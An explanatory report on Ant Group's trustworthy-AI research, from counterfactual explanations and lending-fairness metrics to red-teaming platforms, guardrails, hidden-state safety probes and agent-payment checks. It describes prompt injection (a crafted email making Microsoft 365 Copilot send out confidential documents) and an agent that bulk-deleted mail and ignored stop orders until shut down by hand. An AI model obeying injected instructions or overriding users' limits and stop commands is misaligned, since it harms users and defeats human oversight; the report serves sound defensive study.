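A counterfactual explanation is a small change to a case that would have reversed the model's decision. Ant's method COCO uses such changes to work out which facts mattered. Fang, Zhou and colleagues designed it for any model that chooses between two answers, such as "block" and "allow" (*Interpreting Model Predictions with Constrained Perturbation and Counterfactual Instances*, 2022).

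COCO first creates altered versions of a case with MixUp, which blends two records, $x' = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\tilde{x}$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Blending real records helps avoid absurd values, such as a negative number of logins. COCO then applies the alterations under constraints to find cases where the decision flips, and uses those cases to calculate each fact's importance.

In an invented example of the same idea, a model gives a payment 3 points for each login in the past hour, 5 for every 1,000 yuan and 10 for an unfamiliar phone, and blocks any payment that scores 50 or more. A payment of 3,000 yuan from an unfamiliar phone after 12 logins scores 36 + 15 + 10 = 61, so the model blocks it. An honest payment of 1,000 yuan from a familiar phone after two logins scores 11.

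Averaging the two login counts gives seven logins and a total of 46 points, so the payment goes through. It would also go through with eight logins, for a total of 49. Changing only the amount to 1,000 yuan, or only the phone, gives a total of 51 and the payment stays blocked, so the login count matters most.

Fang and colleagues compared COCO with two standard methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP credits each fact with the average amount it adds to the prediction, taken over every possible order of adding the facts. With the honest payment as the baseline, it would attribute 30 of the 50 extra points to logins and 10 each to the amount and the phone. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on slightly altered copies of the case. Here it would roughly recover the points per login, per 1,000 yuan and for the phone. Both methods describe what raised the score, while a counterfactual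 shows what would have let the payment through.

According to the paper's abstract, COCO identified the most important facts better than SHAP and LIME on several datasets. AntTech adds that COCO was more stable. How much these results mean depends on the test, because there is no list of the "true" reasons for a complex model's decision to check explanations against. For example, a test that changed the top-ranked facts and counted reversed decisions would favour a method built around reversals.

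Ant has applied COCO to its risk models, where it identified login frequency and transaction anomaly indices as decisive. These reasons may help an analyst who knows how Ant calculates the indices, but a customer told only that an "anomaly index" was high would still not know what had gone wrong.

Another limit of counterfactuals is that a single one may point to a fact the person cannot change, even if changing something else would also have worked. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), the paper that proposed them for automated decisions, therefore suggests offering several. It also notes that people can use a counterfactual without understanding the model.

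The advice can also be fragile. *Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (2023) gives the example of an applicant who is told that earning 200 dollars more would secure a loan, but who may still be refused after earning 199 or 201 dollars more. Similarly, in the blocked payment example, a customer who cut the logins to eight but spent 3,300 yuan would score 50.5 and fail again. Recommending five logins would leave more room for error but require a bigger change than necessary.

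Explanations can also help fraudsters. The 2017 paper calls an adversarial example essentially "a counterfactual by a different name", because both are small changes that reverse a decision. If a company tells blocked customers that eight logins would have been acceptable, any thief among them learns the limit too. The company can give detailed reasons to its own investigators and vaguer ones to customers, but then the people whose payments it blocks benefit less from explainability.

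Ant's later work includes *CMACE*, a 2024 paper from Ant and Zhejiang Lab in which Yin and Yang look for the smallest input change that reverses a black-box model's decision. Ant also built a system that writes explanations of suspected money laundering for investigators. It stores expert knowledge as paths in a graph, links the text it generates to those paths and corrects errors with rules. AntTech's *Trusted AI Research at Ant Group* reports "significant gains" from this system but gives no figures.

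### Measuring fairness in lending

A model can be accurate and well explained but still unfair, and whether it counts as unfair depends partly on the fairness metric. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Approved | 600 | 450 |
| Approved and would repay | 560 | 420 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 45% |
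| Share of good payers approved | 70% | 70% |
| Share of bad payers approved | 20% | 7.5% |

Statistical parity requires equal approval rates across groups, and this lender fails by 15 percentage points. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group, and the lender passes. Equality of odds requires equal approval rates across groups for both good and bad payers. The lender fails this test because bad payers in group A get loans far more often than those in group B. *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool* (2024) describes earlier credit research that used statistical parity and equality of odds.

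Satisfying one metric can lose the lender money. To raise group B's approval rate to 60%, the lender would have to approve 150 more people. Of the 550 it refused, 180 would repay and 370 would not, so if it picked the 150 at random, about two-thirds of the new loans would fail. Someone who thinks past discrimination caused the difference in repayment may still want the approval rates to move closer together, and calculating the defaults doesn't settle whether they should.

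A real lender could only estimate the 70%, because it cannot know how many of the people it refused would have repaid. Ant raised this problem in its 2021 list of research topics, and in 2022 its researchers presented RMT-Net, a network that takes past refusals into account and draws on causal inference. AntTech says the work on stable and robust models that included RMT-Net improved accuracy in risk control and identity checks, but does not report whether RMT-Net narrowed any gap between groups.

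A fairness dashboard at Ant that tracked overall approval rates would flag the invented lender, but one that tracked approval rates among good payers would not. AntTech reports no measured disparity and does not say which metric Ant uses or which groups it compares.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of another fintech lender, shows what publication could look like. It breaks down default rates and returns by race and gender, and estimates what would happen if the lender's risk model took both characteristics into account. Approval rates would fall by about 0.5 percentage points for men and rise by about 1.5 for women, while interest rates would rise for Black borrowers and for men. Publishing these figures makes it possible to discuss the trade-off between more approvals for women and higher rates for Black borrowers.

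The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ant* is an outside assessment of the company's digital inclusion. It ranked Ant 131st of 200, with 22.6 points out of 100, based on areas such as access, skills and innovation. The score does not show whether Ant's models treat similar borrowers alike.

### A fairness contest for face detection

The clearest public fairness result from the wider group comes from Ant International, a Singapore-based payments company that now operates separately from Ant Group. In December 2025 the company announced that it had won a contest on fair face detection at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Entrants had to tell AI-generated faces from real ones equally well for different groups of people. The company said its model combined several specialised networks and trained one part to spot fakes while another trained that part to ignore sensitive traits.

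In *The Competition of Fairness in AI Face Detection*, Hu, Wang and colleagues divided faces into six groups by gender and skin tone, ranked each competing detector on four fairness metrics and averaged the ranks. To qualify, a detector also had to beat a baseline on a performance measure such as AUC.

The rules had a serious loophole. TranSpread's *Fairness or folly* (2026), a press release about the published results, says that the top two teams achieved near-perfect fairness scores by classifying every image as fake, which made them right 50% of the time and wrong about every real face. Such a detector can still have a good AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and the real faces can rank lowest even when every score is above the 0.5 cut-off for fake. The press release does not name the teams, but Ant International's entry was one of the two if the final ranking matches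 the company's announcement.

The organisers' account differs from the company's in other ways. Ant International counted 162 teams, while Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Competition of Fairness in AI-generated Face Detection*, report more than 64 registered teams and 158 participants, with 11 teams above the baseline. They say the top-ranked solution achieved fairness through careful data selection, a mixture of networks and combining predictions from altered copies of each image, without explicitly optimising for demographic groups. The company emphasised the part of its model that counters bias.

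The win has little bearing on credit, because the organisers can check whether each image is real or fake, while a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Deepfake detection can still affect lending indirectly, because a customer whose real face fails an identity check may be unable to open an account and so never reach the credit model. Ant International says it is adding the technology to identity checks and that its measures against deepfakes detect more than 99.8% of them. Judging fairness would also require the rate at which the system rejects real customers in each group. The loophole applies to lending as well, since a lender that refused everyone would have equal approval rates across groups.

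### When one requirement works against another

The finding in *FinBrain 2.0* that adversarial training can widen gaps between groups comes from *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020). The groups in that study are the classes a model has to recognise, such as "cat" or "ship", not groups of people. In a fraud model the classes are "fraud" and "honest", so a gap between them means the model makes more mistakes on one than on the other. It does not in itself mean that women or migrants fare worse.

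Differences in accuracy between classes could still lead to differences between groups of customers. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) attributes the differences between classes partly to similar features that some classes share. Some honest customers resemble fraudsters, such as people who have just arrived in a city and use a new phone. If adversarial training makes a model more likely to flag cases near the boundary between honest and fraudulent behavior, those customers could be refused more often. Ant could check this by comparing false alarms for such customers before and after the training.

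Methods that improve results on the weaker classes can lower overall accuracy or robustness, as happened when the 2020 study gave those classes more weight. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) instead adjusts the attack strength for each class, and reports 5–10% better accuracy on the worst class than other methods. Its tests used standard image collections, so the size of the gain on payment data is unknown.

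Fairness also conflicts with privacy. To measure a disparity, a lender has to know or estimate which group each applicant belongs to, but privacy rules encourage it to collect less data. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* had to estimate borrowers' race with BISG, a method that uses surnames and places of residence. The problem is harder when two companies use CAESAR to train a model together. If the bank knows a customer's gender and the payment company holds the fraud labels, neither can calculate error rates by gender on its own, and they would need a further secure computation.

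## From testing risk models to safeguarding language models and agents

Since 2022, Ant has moved from testing fraud models to safeguarding language models and agents. A fraud model returns a score, so its owner can list in advance most of the ways it can go wrong. A language model can return any text. An agent, which is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with tools on a user's behalf, can also spend money or delete files.

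### Yijian, a testing platform for other people's models

Ant, CAICT and Tsinghua University launched Yijian (蚁鉴), a platform for testing AI models, on 1 September 2022. Developers could use it for free, according to AntTech's *Highlights from the 2022 World AI Conference*. The platform handles text, images, tables and sequences, such as an account's payments in chronological order. It attacks a model with adversarial examples, reports the weak points and helps the developer strengthen the model. At launch it evaluated only robustness, but Ant Group said more functions would follow.

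AntTech gives no formula for Ant's robustness score. One simple score is the share of normal performance that a model keeps under attack. On the ACM papers, for example, the graph network HAN kept 57% of its normal score after one false link and 26% after five. A robustness score therefore means little unless it is reported with the strength of the attack.

Within a year Yijian was testing language models. AntTech's *Ensuring Trustworthy and Secure AI* reports on a talk at the 2023 Pujiang Innovation Forum by Sun Bowen, the platform's technical lead. By then Yijian had more than a million test cases and 199 sub-categories of risk, covering content, data and ethics. The earlier tests checked whether a small change could reverse a decision, while the new ones check whether any prompt can draw out a harmful answer, which no finite set of prompts can settle.

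The free edition, *YiJian-Community*, shows how such a test runs. It loads a set of questions, rewrites them if the user wishes with one of 13 attack methods for text, collects the model's answers and labels them. Its metrics include the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attack prompts that get a harmful answer}}{\text{all attack prompts}}$$

If 30 of 200 attack prompts succeed, the attack success rate is 15%. A model that refuses every question scores a perfect 0%, so testers also need to measure how often it refuses harmless questions. The free edition labels answers with lightweight methods. According to its documentation, the professional edition gives more accurate results. The professional edition has more than 50 attack techniques and can also test agents.

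Ant has also helped write testing guidance for others. *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (Wang and Peng, 2024) sets out a procedure for measuring how well language models resist adversarial attacks. Wang and Peng wrote it for the World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), an international standards body, whose working group had co-chairs from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Controls on data, training and answers

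In the same 2023 talk, Sun described controls at three stages. Ant first removes toxic material from the training data. During training, it uses adversarial examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for acceptable answers. When the model is in use, Ant tests its reliability and uses knowledge graphs to help keep its answers factual.

Three filters then check live conversations. "Fence defence" looks for risky intent in the user's message, "rapid defence" lets staff respond quickly to a newly found attack, and "scenario defence" takes the setting into account. For example, asking about the maximum dose of a medicine is ordinary with a hospital's assistant but more worrying in some other conversations.

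Ant sells the testing and the filters together as Yitianjian (蚁天鉴), which combines Yijian 2.0 with a defence platform called Tianjian. AntTech's *Key Insights from Wang Weiqiang's Speech on Large‑Model Security* summarises a talk in Guangzhou on 19 December, apparently in 2023. Wang said the data filter could screen billions of risk samples a day and had significantly reduced the untreated model's risk rate. AntTech gives neither the rate nor the size of the drop. Wang also dated Ant's investment in trustworthy AI to 2015, so the company itself gives the same date as the news report on Gartner's list.

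The name Tianjian is older than the language-model product. In a 2022 evaluation of content review services, CAICT gave a Tianjian filter for text and images its top rating, five stars, according to AntTech's *Ant Security's Tianjian Content Risk Control System Receives Five‑Star Rating*. It later rated Ant's detector of AI-generated images, video and audio "Excellent", with an F1 of 0.99 (AntTech's *Ant Group's AIGC Security Detection System Earns Top Rating*). F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are correctly flagged, with recall, the share of real cases caught. Both tests were external, although CAICT is also Ant's partner on Yijian. Neither measured how well Yitianjian stops a language model from giving a harmful answer.

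### The 2024 papers and the place of fairness

Ant's name appears on three documents about language models from 2024. One is a white paper on security assessment by Ant, the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory. It reviews nearly 20 models, including GPT and LLaMA, and recommends testing models with both metrics and attacks (AntTech's *2024 Generative Large Model Security Assessment White Paper Released*).

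In July, Ant, Tsinghua, Zhongguancun Laboratory and others released a white paper on large-model security practice. It divides the work into security, reliability and controllability. Security covers data, models, systems, content and ethics. Reliability means consistent, accurate and truthful output, and controllability means that people can understand the model and step in (AntTech's *2024 Large Model Security Practice Whitepaper Unveiled at the World AI Conference*).

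The September report with CAICT is narrower, proposing a framework for fields such as finance and healthcare, where a wrong answer can have serious consequences (AntTech's *Large Model Industry Trustworthy Application Framework Research Report*). The table shows how AntTech's summaries of all three documents treat the four original requirements.

| | Assessment white paper | Practice white paper | Framework with CAICT |
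|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | One of four dimensions | A property to improve | Not a heading |
| Privacy | One of four dimensions | A property to improve; data protection is part of security | Not a heading |
| Explainability | Not a dimension | A property to improve; human understanding is part of controllability | Not a heading |
| Fairness | Not a dimension | A property to improve | Not a heading |
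| Other headings | Ethics, factuality | Security, reliability, controllability | Professionalism, controllability, authenticity, security |

Wang presented the new grouping as an addition within the existing framework, and the practice white paper still lists all four requirements. But fairness is no longer a heading, and ethics is the nearest substitute. One likely reason is that a filter checks one text at a time. It can block a slur, but if an assistant gives women worse loan advice than men, each answer may look acceptable alone, and someone has to compare many answers across groups to see the difference.

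Ant's staff still talk about fairness. In July 2026 Li Zhenhua, head of Ant's research institute, named skewed training data as an ethical risk in medical AI, because models trained on it may recognise illness less accurately in some groups of people (Caixin, 2026).

The practice white paper also reports that more than 20 outside institutions had adopted Yitianjian by mid-2024, and that a government assistant using such protections could handle up to 500,000 concurrent attacks. The attack figure measures capacity and does not show how many of the attacks the system recognised.

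In 2024, Ant International, the database company OceanBase and Ant Digital Technologies became independent units with their own boards. The 2026 guardrails come from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, so they and Ant International's face detector belong to separately run businesses.

### SingGuard, a guardrail that takes its rules at run time

A guardrail is a model or component that checks another model's inputs or outputs for unsafe content. Most guardrails learn a fixed list of forbidden subjects during training. *SingGuard* (2026), which checks both text and images, lets a company write its own rules and supply them with each request. For example, if a bank's rules forbid its assistant to recommend particular funds, SingGuard should flag "This fund did well last year and would suit you," even though that sentence breaks no general safety rule.

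To teach this, the lab edited rules and relabelled the same examples to match. An answer that was unsafe under a broad rule might become safe once an exemption was added, so the model could not rely on memorised subjects. SingGuard can answer at once, or go through the rules one by one and give its reasoning. A third mode makes a quick judgement, then reasons further only if needed.

The lab's benchmark has 56,340 examples, some of which pair a harmless picture with a harmless sentence that together imply something unsafe. SingGuard had the best average F1 in each of six groups of benchmarks, which together cover 35 datasets. It had more difficulty following new rules. When the rules changed, its slow mode judged 74.15% of cases correctly, compared with 64.65% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. A company using its own rules would still see about one wrong decision in four on such a test.

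### SingGuard-NSFA and attacks on agents

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) cites a case in which a single crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out confidential documents. The paper's guardrail (NSFA stands for "Not Secure For Agents") covers 185 risk variants in seven domains, including information theft, malicious code, tool misuse and requests that waste computing power.

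The safeguard model checks the user's request first, because the agent's actions may be irreversible. It then checks the agent's response for anything the first check missed. For audits, the model writes out its reasoning. For live traffic, small classifiers called heads read the model's internal representation of the text and return a verdict in about 50 milliseconds. To cover a new risk, engineers train another head and leave the rest unchanged. Increasing the number of heads from 5 to 50,000 added only 9 milliseconds.

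The lab tested SingGuard-NSFA on two benchmarks it had built, with 63,431 requests and 29,972 responses in 133 languages. Seven language models voted on each sample, and the lab discarded any sample without at least four matching votes. All four sizes of SingGuard-NSFA scored at least 94% F1, 6 to 12 points above the best competitors. The lab used different prompt templates for the training and test data and removed near-duplicates. But the training and test data both follow the lab's own classification of risks and come from similar pipelines, which favours its models.

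A third benchmark is a better check, because its 562 original samples come from five public collections by other groups. There the largest model scored 91.29%. This benchmark contains 2,315 risky requests among 3,435, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have perfect recall and a precision of 67.4%:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.674 \times 1}{0.674 + 1} \approx 0.805$$

The model's real gain is therefore from about 80% to 91%. The lab also extracted the malicious instructions from the surrounding tool output or conversation. In real use, an instruction may be in the middle of a long web page, where it could be harder for a guardrail to detect.

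SingGuard-NSFA checks one request or one response at a time. It covers 8 of the 17 agent threats in one list and 6 of the 10 in another, both from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The threats it does not cover include failures that spread between agents and weaknesses in the surrounding software. Ant Group (2026) says it already uses its safety advances in Alipay AI Pay and the health app AQ, but gives no results from either.

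BestHub's *Ant Group and Five Universities Unveil Agent3σ* describes a platform that Ant and five universities built to test for risks that appear only as an agent works. The platform gives agents tasks in realistic environments and looks for damage such as deleted files, dangerous commands and leaked credentials.

### SingProbe reads signals inside the model

An ordinary guardrail has to read the whole text again, which takes time and computing power. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that needs less of both. As a language model writes, it produces hidden states, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. SingProbe takes these from three layers of the model and passes them to a small network. After each token, the network returns eight scores for the user's intent, one for the safety of the answer and one for the risk of hallucination, meaning invented or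 unsupported statements. An application can then give a warning, stop the answer or start again (财经网's *蚂蚁开源大模型安全护栏SingProbe，已适配29个主流开源模型* (2026)).

Training such a probe is awkward, because datasets usually label a whole answer as safe or unsafe. An unsafe answer may begin with three harmless sentences, and the probe should not learn to treat those as dangerous. SingProbe therefore gives each token a weight in training:

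$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(\beta p_t/T)}{\sum_i \exp(\beta p_i/T)}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probe's current estimate of the risk at token $t$, and $T$ controls how sharply the weights differ. The factor $\beta$ is near 0 early in training, when the estimates are all alike, and can rise to 1. If four tokens have estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and $T$ is 0.2, each token gets a quarter of the weight when $\beta$ is 0. When $\beta$ is 1, the last token gets about 95%, so the label "unsafe" applies mainly to the token the probe rates as riskiest. In a safe answer, the same rule gives the most weight to tokens the probe wrongly rates as risky, which trains it to lower those estimates.

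To test timing, the lab built SingStreamBench, which has 210 hand-checked samples and a larger version with 2,428. Three language models had to agree on the label of each original example. Another step adds one sentence at a time and records where the answer first becomes unsafe. Besides ordinary answers, there are five kinds of harder case:

- a dangerous question that the model safely refuses
- a harmless opening that continues safely
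- an unsafe answer behind background information or a disclaimer
- a question buried in extra context
- one dangerous question among several harmless ones

A good guardrail stays silent until the unsafe sentence and then reacts quickly.

SingProbe with the model Ling-3.0-flash averaged an F1 of 0.8728 over eight benchmarks for classifying finished answers, compared with 0.8604 for the best separate guardrail. It came third at classifying users' requests, with 0.8674, behind YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B and GPT-5.1. Its average AUC for locating the unsafe part of an answer was 0.9481, compared with 0.8988 for the best separate guardrail. The lab also trained two other probes with the same data and model. One weighted all tokens equally and scored 0.9228. The other used the lab's own version of Anthropic's method, which, like SingProbe, gives risky tokens more weight, and scored 0.9478, barely below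 SingProbe. About half of SingProbe's advantage over separate guardrails in this task thus seems to come from the hidden states and the training data, and the other half from weighting the tokens.

On five collections of harmless questions, SingProbe wrongly flagged 0.08% of requests and 0.01% of answers. At a million conversations a day, it would wrongly flag about 800 requests and 100 answers.

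The results for hallucination are weaker. On existing answers, SingProbe had an AUC of 0.8012 and its closest rival, DRIFT, had 0.8000. When the model wrote its own answers, SingProbe's lead was larger, 0.7271 to 0.6546. On one set of difficult reasoning tasks, SingProbe scored 0.4884, slightly worse than guessing. In these live tests, another language model decided which answers were wrong by comparing them with reference answers.

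The probe increased the time per token by 0.18% to 0.45%. 智东西's *蚂蚁开源大模型安全内生护栏SingProbe Infra，已适配29个主流开源模型* (2026) calls this a measurement in production, but the technical report describes a controlled load test with up to 32 requests at once. If the probe also checks the user's prompt before the answer starts, the first token takes about 1% to 2% longer.

SingProbe can also help steer an answer. In one experiment, the lab chose 16 openings that could lead to either safe or unsafe text and generated many continuations. About 76% were unsafe. When the lab dropped the half with the highest early scores, 53% of the remaining continuations were unsafe. A medical version, SingProbe-Med, corrected 25.03% of the original model's wrong answers, according to 智东西. Its report omits how many right answers the intervention made wrong, so readers can't calculate the net benefit.

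All the scores for SingGuard, SingGuard-NSFA and SingProbe come from Ant's AI Security Lab. The outside ratings by CAICT cover other products. Outsiders can check SingProbe themselves because inclusionAI's *SingProbe* page offers the probes and the 210-sample benchmark for download. Ant has adapted SingProbe to 29 open models. A company that rents a closed model cannot add SingProbe because the company has no access to the model's hidden states.

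### APASS and payments made by agents

Some failures involve no attacker and no harmful text. Fu Shan of CAICT described an executive who connected an agent to a mailbox in February 2026 and told it to ask before deleting anything. During a long task, the software compressed its record of the conversation and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting mail in bulk and ignored several orders to stop, so the executive had to shut down the computer by hand. A guardrail that checks one message at a time might miss this error, because deleting old mail is an ordinary request. To catch it, a system has to keep track of what the user allowed.

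Payments raise the same difficulty. Chen Liang, chief technology officer of Ant's security division, said most of the protections built for Alipay still apply, but that an agent may now pay when the customer is absent and have wider permission than a standing payment order gives (财经网's *蚂蚁大安全CTO陈亮：智能体商业规模化落地时，安全需要解决的核心问题是信任* (2026)). On 11 September 2026, Ant launched APASS, a service that checks agents in commercial transactions.

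APASS links the identities of the registered agent, the copy that is running now, and the person or company responsible for it. According to *Science and Technology Daily* (2026), APASS verifies the agent's identity and authority before a payment, looks for abnormal behaviour and departures from what the user asked during the payment, and keeps evidence afterwards so that investigators can work out who was responsible.

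Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a train ticket for up to 500 yuan. An unknown agent should fail the identity check, and a known agent that tries to spend 800 yuan should fail the authority check. If the agent spends 450 yuan on a gift card, it stays within the limit, so only comparing the purchase with the customer's intent can reveal the problem. This last check is the most difficult because customers often give vague instructions. Making it stricter would catch more mistakes but also block more purchases that customers wanted.

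At the launch, Ant said that more than a million agents had connected to APASS and that 110,000 of them, about 11%, were active. They came from 442 providers. These figures measure adoption. Judging the checks would require knowing what share of bad payments they stop and what share of good payments they refuse, the same two rates that matter for a fraud model. Chen said that commerce by agents was still at an early stage.

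Ant is also helping to write standards for such systems. WDTA, Ant, Tsinghua, China Telecom and more than twenty other organisations issued a standard for testing the security of a single agent in operation (AntTech's *How Can We Build Trustworthy AI with Systemic Multi‑Agent Governance?*). In September 2026 the Cybersecurity Association of China started work on two more, with Ant among the drafters. Under the first, which covers agent identity, an agent would receive permissions for a particular task and lose them when the task ends. The second covers monitoring an agent from the user's first instruction to the result. APASS performs much the same checks, so Ant has a commercial interest in what the standards require.
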